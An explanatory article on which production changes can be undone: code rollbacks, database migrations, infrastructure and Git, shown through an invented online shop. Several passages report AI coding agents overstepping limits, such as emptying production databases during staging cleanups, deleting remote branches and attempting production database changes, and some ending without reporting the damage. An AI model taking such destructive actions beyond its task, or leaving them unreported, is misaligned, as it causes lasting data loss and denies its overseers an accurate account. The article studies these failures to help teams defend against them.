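# Which production changes can be undone: rollback limits for deployments, database migrations, infrastructure and Git history

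## What a rollback restores and what it leaves changed

A rollback returns all or part of a software system to an earlier version or state, and it is usually the first remedy when a change goes wrong. If a new version of a website shows errors, for example, the team can run a command and have the old version serving customers again in about a minute. This restores only the program. Records that the faulty version wrote are still in the database, and messages it sent are still in people's inboxes. If it deleted a column of data, the old program now runs against a database without that column.

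AI coding agents now make some of these changes. They are language models that write code and run commands, such as database statements or deployment tools, with whatever access their users give them. Sometimes that access includes production, the live system users depend on, as well as staging, the copy a team keeps for testing.

The example here is an invented online shop. Its database has 2,000,000 customer rows, one per customer, and the shop takes 300 orders an hour, or one every twelve seconds.

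### Four parts, and what exists only once

The shop's production system consists of running code, a database, cloud infrastructure and a Git repository. State is the stored information the system needs to continue from where it is. These four parts differ in how much state they hold that exists nowhere else.

The running code is the program that shows products and takes payments. A deployment replaces it with another version, and the platform usually keeps the old one available. On Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across a group of servers, the command *kubectl rollout undo* returns a deployment to its previous version or to a numbered older one. If every running copy were lost, the team could still rebuild the program from its source. Running code rarely holds anything unique, except what a careless design leaves in a server's memory, such as half-filled shopping carts.

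The database is different because it is the system of record, or source of truth. O'Reilly's *Derived Data*, a part of the textbook *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, defines this as the store with the authoritative version of the data. When a customer changes her address, the shop records the change there first. A program can recompute derived data, such as a cache of frequently viewed product pages, from the source. Losing the cache slows the shop for a while, but if the customer table is lost, 2,000,000 addresses are gone unless somebody copied them earlier.

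Cloud infrastructure is the rented servers, networks, disks and database services on which everything else runs. Many teams describe these in files, a practice known as infrastructure as code, and use a tool such as Terraform to create the real resources from the files. The team can therefore rebuild a deleted server or network. It can also rebuild a deleted database service, but the new database will be empty because the files contain settings such as disk size, not the stored data.

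Git stores the history of the source code as a chain of saved versions, called commits. Every developer who copies the repository also gets its history, so an old commit normally exists on several machines. Uncommitted edits and commits that nobody else has fetched exist on only one machine.

### What a coding agent can reach, and what its undo button covers

*How Claude Code works*, by the AI company Anthropic, says that its coding agent, Claude Code, can run any command that the user could run in their terminal. If that terminal holds a password for the production database, the agent can get into production, even if no one meant to give it access.

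Before Claude Code edits a file, it saves the current contents so that the user can return to that point. According to its documentation, it cannot checkpoint actions on databases, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call other services) or deployments. Anthropic also explains that a rewind leaves in place any changes that shell commands made to files, as well as most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. The checkpoints in Cline, another coding agent, are also snapshots of project files, although its maker tells users that with them the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose undo log tracks only file operations made through its own tools. A developer used to this kind of undo may wrongly expect it to work on a database.

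Even a small task can cause lasting loss. `DROP TABLE customers;` removes the table and all 2,000,000 of its rows. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that a configuration manages. Anthropic now blocks these Git and Terraform commands in Claude Code's automatic mode unless the user asked for that result.

A routine cleanup request can end in permanent data loss. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models short, ordinary tasks on nine kinds of database, each filled with a synthetic shop's data. One cleanup task began "Staging is full of junk from last sprint's tests". On Valkey, a store that keeps its data in memory, agents permanently lost protected data in 57 of 432 trials under the default settings. In 23 of those trials, the agent meant to clear staging with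 `FLUSHDB`, which empties the current database, but emptied production because its connection started there. In 15 more, it ran `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server. The rate is a poor guide to what a team should expect from a current product, because the researchers chose the layout that put production first and used models far weaker than commercial agents. But a stronger model could still lose data this way if it ran a short command with a wrong assumption about where it would run.

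Stronger models also make mistakes. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes deletions of remote Git branches after a misread instruction and attempts to change a production database, which the company attributes to an "overeager" model. Such actions are probably a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the sample covers all kinds of work, so an agent with production access may take a much higher or lower share of irreversible actions. In the same study, the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds from request to stop, which leaves a person little time to intervene.

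Asking for permission before each action gives limited protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but someone who has already approved thirty is less likely to notice a harmful one. Claude Code now has an automated check review each action by default, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

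### Three conditions for putting things back exactly

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a research preprint that sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes, names three requirements for undoing such a change completely.

**The earlier state is recorded in full.** The record may be a version history or a copy, but it must exist before the change. Without one, a database that has overwritten 2,000,000 phone numbers with a wrongly formatted version cannot recover the originals. The record must also be complete. Kaya and colleagues restored MySQL and MariaDB, two widely used databases, from a copy of the application's data after a mistaken command had created a new administrator account. This restored the data but left the unwanted account in place, because the copy did not include the server's accounts.

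**Whoever undoes a change must already have permission to write the earlier state back.** Waghmare and Sufi apply this condition to the person or agent who made the change, so it fails if somebody else has to step in. For example, an audit log can show that an agent changed a customer's discount from 10% to 100%, but the agent may not have permission to change it back. A team can meet the condition more easily because it can rely on a colleague with database rights. A backup that only the cloud provider's support staff can reach does not count, at least until they agree to help.

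**A rollback can fully undo a change only if nobody outside the system has seen, received or acted on it.** Suppose an agent's new code emails all 2,000,000 customers a discount code meant for fifty. The team can delete the agent's code and its own record of the email, but customers will still have the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, observes that payments, messages and other outside effects "often have no literal undo" because they are outside the agent's control. Only 27 of the 435 works coded in the survey expose any rollback mechanism.

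The only option in such cases is compensation, a further action that leads to an acceptable state without recreating the old one. A refund, the standard example, returns the money but leaves two entries on the customer's bank statement. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theory of agent execution. A program can always cut an agent's own context back to an earlier point, while changes to the outside world are only as reversible as the individual actions allow. Some leftover changes are trivial. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi on SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, removing a newly created table left behind an empty internal table for numbering rows.

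A correct restore can also cause a new fault because of effects outside the restored system. If the shop charges a card at 14:05 and then restores its database to 14:00, the order will be missing or marked unpaid, and a program that collects outstanding payments may charge the customer again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicate effects among the known failures after a restart.

### Later work has to survive the undo

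An undo can meet all three conditions and still destroy other changes. Suppose the agent changes a product description at 10:00, a colleague corrects the price in the same file at 11:00, and someone restores the 9:59 copy of the file at noon. This brings back the correct description but also erases the price correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's later edit in all eight trials that had one. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four trials where the two had worked on different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to fix.

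The problem is harder to spot in a database, where undoing a change can also delete data added later. In one test, an agent's tool created a table, a row was added, and the creation was then reversed by dropping the table. This deleted the row, but the database matched its original state, so a check that only compared before and after would have reported success. A guard that first checked for later changes blocked the drop. In a test with an altered value, the rollback restored the old value only if the row had not changed since. This worked when a different row had been edited. When the same row had been edited, the rollback changed nothing and the newer value stayed in place.

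They conclude that preserving later work is a separate requirement, to be checked alongside removal of the mistake. Their tests were small and never had two writers at once, so they do not show what happens when a new write arrives during an undo. The shop will face this case because it takes an order every twelve seconds.

### Four verdicts

With these conditions, any production change falls under one of four verdicts.

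| Verdict | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The team can bring back the earlier state in full and keep all later work | A new page layout is broken; the team redeploys the previous version, and the database never changed |
| Restorable for a time | The same, but only until a known deadline | The agent deletes a database service that the provider removes for good after 48 hours |
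| Recoverable with loss | The team can bring back most of the earlier state, but some data or later work is gone | The customer table comes back from last night's backup, without today's changes |
| One-way | The team has no means of bringing the earlier state back | The agent overwrites phone numbers of which nobody has a copy |

A change can be fully undone only if all of its effects can be. A deployment that alters the page layout and also sends a wrong email to every customer cannot be fully undone, even if a rollback quickly restores the layout.

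Some changes can be undone only for a limited time, which starts when the agent acts, even if nobody has noticed the change. ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. One command restores it within that time, but someone who learns of the loss the next morning is too late to use it. The agent may not report the damage. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, at least one in five damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns first.

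### The same dropped table, with and without a backup

Whether a change can be undone depends on more than the command that made it. Suppose the agent drops the shop's customer table at 14:00 and somebody notices at 14:20. Checkout still accepts guests, so orders keep arriving. If the team has no backup, it cannot recover the 2,000,000 customer records.

Now suppose the team made a backup at 02:00. The same change is then recoverable with loss, and the amount lost depends on how the team restores the data. If it restores the whole database to 02:00, the customers return, but the 3,700 orders from the next twelve hours and twenty minutes disappear, although nothing was wrong with the orders table. If it restores the backup into a separate database and copies only the customer table across, it keeps every order but loses the registrations and address changes made since 02:00.

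Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of preparation by using scripts, rather than an agent, to run a fixed set of mistakes on four relational databases. They marked certain rows to track what was lost. Without preparation, the marked rows were permanently lost after 17 of 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation, none of the mistakes caused permanent loss of the marked rows on any of the four databases.

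That zero makes the backup look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers made the backup immediately before the mistakes. No real work happened in between, so the experiment had no orders to lose and could not test whether later work survives. The bleak figures are also somewhat pessimistic, at least for MySQL, which by default keeps a log of changes that the test setup had deliberately emptied. The same statement was permanent in one setup and reversible in the other, and that result does carry over to a real shop.

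A backup also has to be stored where the agent cannot delete it. Under default settings, 392 trials with live agents ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of those the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table stored beside the original. Most of the 215 came from a task that told the agent to remove every table not on a list, and the backup was not on the list. In all three real incidents that Kaya and colleagues recount, agents deleted production databases and the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not access.

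## Checking whether a code deployment can be rolled back

Code is easy to roll back when the program keeps no state, because any copy of it can replace any other. If each of the shop's servers reads a customer's cart from the database, handles one request and writes the cart back, nobody loses anything when a server stops. To roll back, the deployment tool starts copies of the old version, sends requests to them and stops the copies of the new version. It needs only the old build, which is the packaged program that ran before.

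A rollback of this kind ended an outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure (2026) reported that management operations for its network services began failing at 20:30 on 30 September, partly because an earlier change had slowed a control service. Engineers connected the failures with that change at 23:55. They started restoring the old code at 01:15, checked the result in one region and finished at 02:15, when the last customers recovered.

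Most programs keep some state, though. A day earlier, a planned Azure deployment in Sweden had cleared one service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two other defects made most lookups bypass the cache, and traffic to the service behind it rose to about 20 times its normal level. Health checks then kept restarting the overloaded servers, and customers saw failures for nearly six hours. A rollback also restarts servers, so it can empty their caches too.

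### How teams make the switch fast

A rolling deployment replaces the old copies in batches, so the service stays up. It is cheap, but once the new version is everywhere, a rollback has to start all the old copies again. AWS, in *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS*, contrasts this with a blue-green deployment, which runs two complete sets of servers, blue with the old version and green with the new one. Testers try green at a separate address before the deployment tool moves customers to it. Blue keeps running for a set time, during which a single action sends all customers back. The team pays for roughly twice the computing capacity while both sets run.

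In a canary deployment, the new version first goes to a small share of users. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta starts with a few servers or a small region, watches them for a fixed period called the bake time, and widens the release if health checks pass. If a check fails, the pipeline rolls back or pauses and notifies the service's owner. Some teams also put new features behind a feature flag, a setting outside the code that turns a feature on or off. AWS points out that a team can use the flag to switch off a faulty feature without rolling back.

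Switching from green back to blue can take one second, but it doesn't remove the data the new version wrote, because both environments normally share one database.

The release command may also do more than replace the program. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026) is a case study of a team that rolls back by selecting an older build. The team's release command also applies database changes, which stay in place after the rollback. The team takes a database snapshot before every migration but has never tried to restore one. Anyone who lets an agent deploy should therefore read the release script first. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* also advises against sending code, infrastructure and configuration changes through one pipeline together, because a fault in one then forces the team to reverse them all.

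The version saved for rollback can itself be faulty. On 29 October 2025 Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that carries web traffic to many customers' sites, spread a faulty configuration worldwide. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that the servers crashed only during a delayed cleanup step, after the health checks had passed. By then the system had recorded the rollout as a success and updated the "last known good" snapshot that automatic rollback relied on. Microsoft has since lengthened the wait between rollout stages, made the processing immediate so that faults show within ten seconds, and made it easier to return to any earlier snapshot, an option that a team with only one saved version lacks.

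### Data that the old version cannot read

Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri writes that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change of protocol, the agreed form in which programs store data or send it to each other. His simplest example is a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once it has saved anything, the team cannot safely roll back, because the old version cannot decompress the data. If the servers share storage, those still running the old version will fail to read the compressed data even during the deployment.

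In his other example, two servers send each other a short signal, a heartbeat, every five seconds, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in that time. A new version raises the interval to 10 seconds. This looks harmless to someone reviewing an agent's change, who sees only a 5 become a 10. Each version works when all servers run it, but during the deployment, old servers disconnect from new ones after five seconds without a signal. A rollback also mixes the two versions, so it breaks connections too.

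Other small edits have the same effect. Developers of HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, added a new storage type in the middle of a list. The program stored each type by its position in the list, so every later type's number went up by one and no longer matched the old version. Library upgrades can also cause this problem. Amazon avoids saving the Java platform's own data structures because a Java upgrade may change their layout.

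Data that the old version can't read may also be somewhere a team forgets to check. *Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026) lists requests in progress, queues and caches as well as databases. juntao, who writes a newsletter for web developers, adds the user's browser, where web pages often store preferences. After an emergency rollback, the old page may have to read settings that the new page saved.

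Some database products do not allow a return to the previous version after an upgrade. In *Downgrade vs Rollback*, a user called smth had upgraded one server in a cluster running the search engine OpenSearch from version 2.18.0 to 2.19.2 and wanted to go back. The old version would not start on that server's data. The only remedy anyone offered was to restore a snapshot from before the upgrade.

### Two deployments instead of one

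Amazon splits such a change into two deployments, each of which the team can reverse, using a technique called two-phase deployment. Pokkunuri gives the example of a service changing its storage format from XML to JSON. The first deployment, Prepare, enables every server to read both formats while all of them continue to write XML. The second, Activate, makes them write JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to return to |
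|---|---|---|---|
| V1, original | XML | XML | – |
| V2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | V1 |
| V3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | V2 |

Rolling back from V2 to V1 is safe because no JSON exists yet, and rolling back from V3 to V2 is safe because V2 can read the JSON V3 wrote. Rolling back from V3 to V1 is unsafe because V1 cannot read JSON. The team can therefore undo either deployment while it is the latest one, but not both. For the heartbeat, Prepare makes every server tolerate a 10-second gap between signals while all servers still send one every five seconds. Activate then changes the sending interval.

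Three precautions belong to the technique.

After Prepare, every server needs to be checked for V2, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers is healthy. If 38 of 40 servers have V2 and two still run V1, those two will fail on every JSON record they read after Activate, which is about 5% of reads if the load is even. When Pokkunuri changed a protocol across Amazon's DynamoDB database service, he verified each phase on every server.

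**Waiting between Prepare and Activate** gives faults in V2, or in anything that shipped with it, time to appear while it is still safe to roll back to V1. Amazon calls this wait the bake period and usually makes it a few days.

Old records stay in XML until somebody rewrites them in JSON, which Amazon calls backfilling. A team can remove the code that reads XML only after every record is in JSON. The expand and contract pattern follows the same order for database columns.

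Sometimes a single deployment is enough. Amazon usually designs its programs to accept fields they do not recognise and, where feasible, to keep them when saving the record again. An old server can then update a record that contains a new field without erasing that field. Amazon also stores a format version number with the data, so operators can see which format each record uses.

Google now sells the same idea as a product feature. Upgrades to the Kubernetes control plane, the programs that manage everything else in Kubernetes, were hard to reverse partly because of etcd, the database where the control plane keeps its records. Google's *Empowering etcd Reliability* (2024) acknowledged that before etcd 3.6 nobody could safely downgrade etcd's data after a newer version had touched it. Fan and Zhou's *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* describes an upgrade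 in Google's managed Kubernetes service that first installs the new programs but keeps the old version's behaviour. The customer can choose to have this stage last between six hours and seven days. The new features then come on, after which Google Cloud does not allow a return to the previous minor version.

The change can be undone until the chosen period ends, when Google completes the upgrade automatically. Since 2026, Amazon's counterpart, EKS, has allowed rollback within seven days of an upgrade, according to InfoQ's *Amazon EKS Adds Kubernetes Version Rollback Within 7 Days of an Upgrade* (2026). Each rollback goes back one minor version.

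### A rollback at minute 30

Suppose the shop runs on 40 servers, which together save 20 records a second, mostly shopping carts. An agent's new version stores carts as JSON instead of XML. The deployment tool updates four servers at minute 0 and four more every five minutes. At minute 30, before the next batch, the team notices wrong prices in the new version and orders a rollback.

The servers save 20 × 300 = 6,000 records in five minutes. If the load is even across servers, the share of records in JSON equals the share of servers on the new version.

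| Minutes | Servers on the new version | Records saved as JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 4 of 40 | 600 |
| 5–10 | 8 | 1,200 |
| 10–15 | 12 | 1,800 |
| 15–20 | 16 | 2,400 |
| 20–25 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 25–30 | 24 | 3,600 |
| Total | | 12,600 |

That is 35% of the 36,000 records saved in the half hour. It is the minimum, since it assumes all 24 servers roll back at once. If the tool rolls them back four at a time, starting at minute 30, the servers still running the new version save another 9,000 JSON records before the last one stops at minute 55.

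Without a Prepare phase, the old version cannot read any of the 12,600 carts. Just before the rollback, 16 of the 40 servers still ran the old version, so a request for one of these carts failed about 40% of the time. After the rollback, every such request fails. The rollback fixes the wrong prices, but customers who used the shop in the last half hour may be unable to open their carts.

The data is still intact at this point. The team can convert the 12,600 records back to XML with a script, if it can identify them, or write and deploy a version that reads both formats. Either fix takes time during an incident, and the team must also stop the old program from damaging the records. If the program treats an unreadable cart as empty and saves it, the contents are lost and the change becomes recoverable with loss.

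If the shop deploys a Prepare phase a few days earlier, it rolls back to V2. The same 12,600 records are in JSON, but every server can read them, so no one has to convert them. The shop only has to avoid rolling back to V1 until someone has rewritten those records as XML.

### What 123 failed upgrades had in common

Mixed versions cause a large share of real upgrade failures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, studied 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems, including the Cassandra database and the Kafka messaging system. They searched the projects' bug trackers for resolved reports containing the word "upgrade", picked cases at random and discarded failures that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version. At least two people examined each case.

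In 77 of the 123 cases (63%), two versions formatted or interpreted data differently. Of these cases, 60% involved stored data and the other 40% involved network messages. Of all the failures, 82 affected all or most users, and 34 stopped the entire cluster. Of the 112 reports with usable version information, 70 came after the release, so testing had missed most of the faults.

A new version can prevent a rollback without ever serving a request. In one Cassandra case, version 4.0 failed to start on tables that 3.11.4 had stored in a particular old layout, but before failing it wrote entries to its log of changes. When users then tried to return to 3.11.4, that version crashed on the log.

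The study counts failed upgrades, so it cannot show how often rollbacks work. Its researchers point out that users who went back to the old version may not have reported the failure, so the sample probably overrepresents cases that a rollback did not fix. The systems studied are also databases and similar infrastructure, which store far more data in their own formats than an ordinary web shop does.

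None of the failures in the study needed more than three servers to trigger, over half needed only one, and close to 90% needed no special timing, so a small test environment that runs both versions can reproduce most of them. The researchers built a tool that replays a system's existing tests across an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. When they tried it on 15 of the failures they had already studied, it triggered only five, because the existing tests did not create the right data.

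*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 more data-format faults in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, found with a newer tool that generates its own test data. Six of the faults crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. The paper also describes an older Cassandra fault in which a query for one row could return two after an upgrade. A check for error messages would miss this fault.

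### Testing the way back

The steps below follow Amazon's upgrade-downgrade testing. The comparison of contents in steps 2 and 5 is an addition prompted by the Cassandra fault.

1. Set up a test environment with several servers behind each service, in more than one data centre zone, and use the same deployment settings as in production.
2. Start steady traffic that creates records and reads them back in quick succession, and that exercises every API. Note what each record should contain.
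3. Deploy the new version to about half of the servers and hold it there until every API, background process and scheduled job has run at least once.
4. Complete the deployment and hold again for as long.
5. Roll back, half of the servers first and then the rest. Keep reading the records that the new version wrote, and compare their contents with the notes.
6. Pass the change only if no errors or unexpected results appeared at any stage. If it fails, split it into Prepare and Activate and test each separately.

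Two test set-ups at Amazon hid faults that later appeared in production, because the old and new versions never ran side by side. One set-up had a single server for each service. The other had several, but the team updated them all at once to save time. An agent that tests on one machine will probably repeat the first mistake, and a passing test run will then be weak evidence that the deployment can be rolled back.

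When several services exchange data, the order in which they are updated and rolled back also matters. Amazon generally updates the services that read a format before those that write it, and rolls back the writers before the readers. This way, the readers can understand the new format while any service is writing it. A test should use the same orders as production.

### Effects that no redeployment recalls

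A change can pass this test and still have effects that a rollback does not undo. In the minute-30 example, the shop took 150 orders during the half hour, and about 50 of them went through the new version. If that version charged too much, the rollback stops further overcharging, but the customers who placed those 50 orders still need refunds and probably an apology. The rollback also can't unsend confirmation emails with the wrong price. A canary limits the number of affected orders. With four servers on the new version for the same half hour, about 15 orders would have been affected.

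Other systems may already have acted on messages from the deployed code. Many shops send a message, called an event, for each paid order, and the warehouse and accounting programs act on it. Once the warehouse has packed a parcel, rolling back the shop's code does not reverse that. The team has to send a correcting event, and the warehouse program must be able to handle it. Before the deployment, it helps to list the programs that read each event, while there is still time to ask their owners whether they can handle corrections.

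Published packages are harder to withdraw. On npm's public registry of JavaScript packages, nobody can change a published version or reuse its number, even after the version is removed. The author may remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. Removal stops new installations, but copies already on other people's machines remain. For a mistaken removal, npm recommends publishing again under a higher version number. An agent with permission to publish can therefore make a change that cannot be undone with a single command.

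Phone apps fall between the two, because the shop can stop further downloads but cannot reach the phones that already have the new version. Android developers had no easy way to do even that until 2025, when Google announced a halt function for its Play Store (Android Authority, 2025). If a developer halts a full release, Google offers the previous version to new users and to existing users who do not have the halted one. Everyone else keeps the faulty app until the developer publishes a repaired version, as Google recommends, and they install it. Until then, the shop's servers must still answer requests from the faulty app, so a server rollback must not remove anything the app needs.

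## Sorting database schema changes by what they destroy

Rolling back a server does not undo changes to its database. A database's schema is its structure, including its tables, columns, types and rules. Teams usually change it with migrations, which are versioned scripts that run once on each database. Some migrations only add something empty, which the team can remove without losing data. Others delete 2,000,000 values in a fraction of a second, with a command that is no longer.

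### Nine common changes

The verdicts below assume the team has no backup and the change is already permanent. "Old code" means the program before the change.

| Change | Effect on existing data | Does old code still run? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a nullable column (one that may stay empty) | None | Yes, as a rule | Restorable until someone fills it in; after that, removing it deletes the entries |
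| Add an index, which speeds up searches | None | Yes; saving gets slightly slower | Restorable |
| Rename a column or table | None | No, if it uses the old name | Restorable |
| Add a NOT NULL rule, which forbids empty values | None, but the command fails if a row is empty | Until it saves a row without the value | Restorable, unless someone first filled the gaps and kept no list of them |
| Widen a type, such as 20 characters to 50 | None | Usually | Restorable until someone saves a value too long for the old type |
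| Narrow a type, such as 50 characters to 20 | The database rejects the change, or shortens or rounds values | Until it saves a value that no longer fits | One-way for every value that changed |
| Drop a column | All its values become unreachable | No, if it uses the column | One-way |
| Drop a table | All rows go, along with the indexes | No, if it uses the table | One-way |
| Truncate a table | All rows go, but the structure stays | Yes, on an empty table | One-way |

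A backup turns the one-way entries into recoverable with loss.

Renaming a column preserves its data only if the migration uses a rename command. Many tools write migrations by comparing the old schema with the new one. If a developer changes `phone` to `mobile`, the comparison shows one column missing and another added. Alembic, a migration tool for Python, then generates one command that adds `mobile` and another that drops `phone`, and the developer has to correct the script by hand. Anyone reviewing an agent's "rename" should therefore check the generated commands for `DROP COLUMN`.

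Adding a NOT NULL rule to a column can destroy information because the empty values must be filled in first. Suppose the shop's customer table records consent to marketing as yes, no or empty, and 40,000 customers were never asked. The rule cannot take effect while those values are empty, so an agent fills them with "no". Removing the rule later takes one command, but nobody can then tell the customers who refused from those who were never asked. Saving a list of the 40,000 customer IDs beforehand would have prevented this.

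A rehearsal on an empty test database doesn't reveal the problem either, because the rule takes effect immediately on a table with no rows. Prisma, which makes a widely used database tool for JavaScript and TypeScript, warns about this in its advice for coding agents.

Narrowing a column's type can fail with an error or silently change data. PostgreSQL returns an error when a text column is cut to 20 characters and a longer value exists, unless the command includes a conversion that shortens it. But it converts a decimal column to whole numbers without an error, so a price of 19.99 becomes 20 and can't be distinguished from a price that was always 20.

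On SQLite, a migration can delete rows from a table it never names. SQLite cannot change a column's type in place, so tools create a new table, copy the rows into it, drop the old table and rename the new one. If a migration rebuilds a customer table this way while foreign keys are enforced, SQLite deletes every customer row before dropping the old table. If the orders table is set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, those orders are deleted too, and a reviewer who reads only the customer columns will miss this.

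### What a down migration gives back

Many tools pair each migration with a down migration, a script written to reverse it. According to *Active Record Migrations*, a guide for the Ruby on Rails web framework, the schema should be unchanged after running a migration and then its reverse. This standard covers the database's structure but not the values stored in it.

Suppose an agent removes the shop's customer phone numbers with `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone`. The down migration is `ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text`.

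| Customer | Phone before | After the migration | After the down migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 555-0142 | no such column | empty |
| Ben | 555-0178 | no such column | empty |
| Chloe | empty | no such column | empty |

Chloe's row is correct only because she never gave a number. The schema matches the original, so a test that compares schemas passes, and the old program starts without errors. If the original column was NOT NULL, the down migration would probably fail, because it cannot add a required column without a default to a table that already has rows.

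Reversing an addition also destroys data, though less obviously. At 10:00 the shop adds an empty column for delivery notes to its orders table. At 16:00 the new version proves faulty, and someone runs the down migration, which drops the column. If a third of the 1,800 orders taken in those six hours included a note, 600 notes are lost.

| Order | Note at 16:00 | After the down migration | After running the migration again |
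|---|---|---|---|
| 8101 | Leave with neighbour | no such column | empty |
| 8102 | Ring twice | no such column | empty |
| 8103 | empty | no such column | empty |

The original migration deleted nothing, so its reviewers would have seen no risk. Reversing it deletes the notes, and the loss grows for as long as the column is in use. Before running a down migration, the team can run `SELECT count(delivery_note) FROM orders` to count the rows that contain a note. It can then copy those notes to another table, or leave the column in place, since the old program usually ignores it. Many teams never run down migrations in production and repair faults with new migrations instead.

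Down migrations are still useful for removing an index, reversing a rename or dropping a constraint, because none of these changes stored values. They are also convenient on a developer's own machine, where the data does not matter. To test one properly, a team needs a copy of the database with realistic rows. It should run the migration, save records through the new version, run the reverse and compare the values in every affected column. Comparing only the two schemas would have missed the problem in both examples above.

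### Why the phone numbers may still be on the disk

In PostgreSQL, the second table's loss looks less final than it is because Amara's number physically stays in the table for a while. `DROP COLUMN` marks the column as dropped and hides it from every query, but does not immediately rewrite the rows. The command is therefore fast even with 2,000,000 customers, and the table is no smaller afterwards.

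Adding a column called `phone` again does not restore the dropped one, because PostgreSQL creates a new column beside the hidden original. No command makes the hidden column visible again. People have made it visible by editing PostgreSQL's internal tables by hand, but a mistake there can make the whole table unreadable.

The remaining values also disappear as the shop updates customer rows. For each update, PostgreSQL writes a new copy of the row with nothing in the hidden column, and routine cleanup later removes the old copy. If each order updates its customer's row, up to 7,200 numbers are lost each day. Any later command that rewrites the entire table, such as some type changes, removes the rest at once. For a team without a backup, having a specialist recover the remaining values may be a last resort, and the first step would be to stop all writes to the table. Dropping the column still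 counts as destructive. Dropping a table leaves even less to recover, since PostgreSQL deletes the table's files after the change becomes permanent.

### Cancelling a change before the commit

The one proper undo for a schema change is to roll back its transaction before it is committed. A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. `COMMIT` makes them permanent, and until then `ROLLBACK` cancels them. PostgreSQL and SQLite can roll back most schema changes this way. An agent on PostgreSQL can begin a transaction, drop the phone column, notice that a report needs it and roll back without losing any phone numbers. PostgreSQL can even roll back `TRUNCATE` before the commit.

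MySQL and MariaDB work differently. They commit automatically before most schema statements, and again afterwards, so the statement also makes permanent whatever came before it in the transaction. Suppose an agent tries out a cleanup and expects to cancel it:

| Step | PostgreSQL | MySQL and MariaDB |
|---|---|---|
| `BEGIN` | Transaction opens | Transaction opens |
| Delete 50,000 inactive customers | Reversible | Reversible |
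| Add a column to the customer table | Reversible | The deletion becomes permanent, then the column does |
| `ROLLBACK` | Customers return, column goes | Nothing changes |

The agent sees no error on MySQL, so someone used to PostgreSQL could easily believe the rollback had worked. Counting the rows would show whether it had.

On PostgreSQL, too, the protection ends at the commit, which usually comes before anybody knows that the change was wrong. Most database clients commit each statement immediately unless the user has opened a transaction. Keeping a transaction open to test the change isn't practical, because the shop's servers can't use the new structure before the commit, and on PostgreSQL dropping a column blocks all other use of the table until the transaction ends. Holding it open for twenty minutes would leave about 100 orders waiting. A transaction therefore lets the team undo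 mistakes that show up during the migration, such as a wrong row count, but not the loss of a column that a program turns out to need an hour later.

### When a migration stops halfway

The database also determines what a failed migration leaves behind. Rails wraps each migration in a transaction if the database allows it. On other databases, according to the Ruby on Rails guide, the parts that succeeded remain, and somebody has to reverse them by hand.

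A three-step MySQL migration might add a `mobile` column, copy phone numbers into it and then forbid empty values. If the last step fails because some customers have no number, the column exists and holds data, but the tool has not recorded the migration as complete. Running it again may fail at the first step because the column is already there. The down migration is no safer, because its author wrote it for a database where all three steps had succeeded. Flyway, a migration tool common in Java projects, has optional undo scripts with the same weakness.

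On MySQL and MariaDB, putting one schema change in each migration helps ensure that a failure leaves either the old structure or the new one, because recent versions of both databases complete or cancel most individual schema statements as a whole. One exception in PostgreSQL is its option for building an index without blocking writes, which cannot run inside a transaction. A failed attempt leaves an unusable index that the team has to drop. In a Rails migration, reviewers can look for the line `disable_ddl_transaction!`, which turns off the usual transaction.

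Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* describes another approach. The current version, Prisma 8, runs checks before and after each operation. In the documentation's example, a migration stops because three users have no nickname and the column cannot become required. The developer adds a step that fills in the nicknames and runs the same command again, and Prisma skips any operation whose result is already in the database. This makes a second attempt much safer, but the nicknames the developer chooses, like the shop's consent answers, are hard to tell apart from real ones.

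### How tools mark a change that has no way back

In Rails, a developer can block a reversal by making the down migration raise an `IrreversibleMigration` error, which shows anyone who tries to run it a message that the change cannot be reversed. The Rails 7.1 guide recommends this for migrations that destroy data. It also notes that Rails cannot automatically reverse a change of column type, because the migration doesn't state the earlier type.

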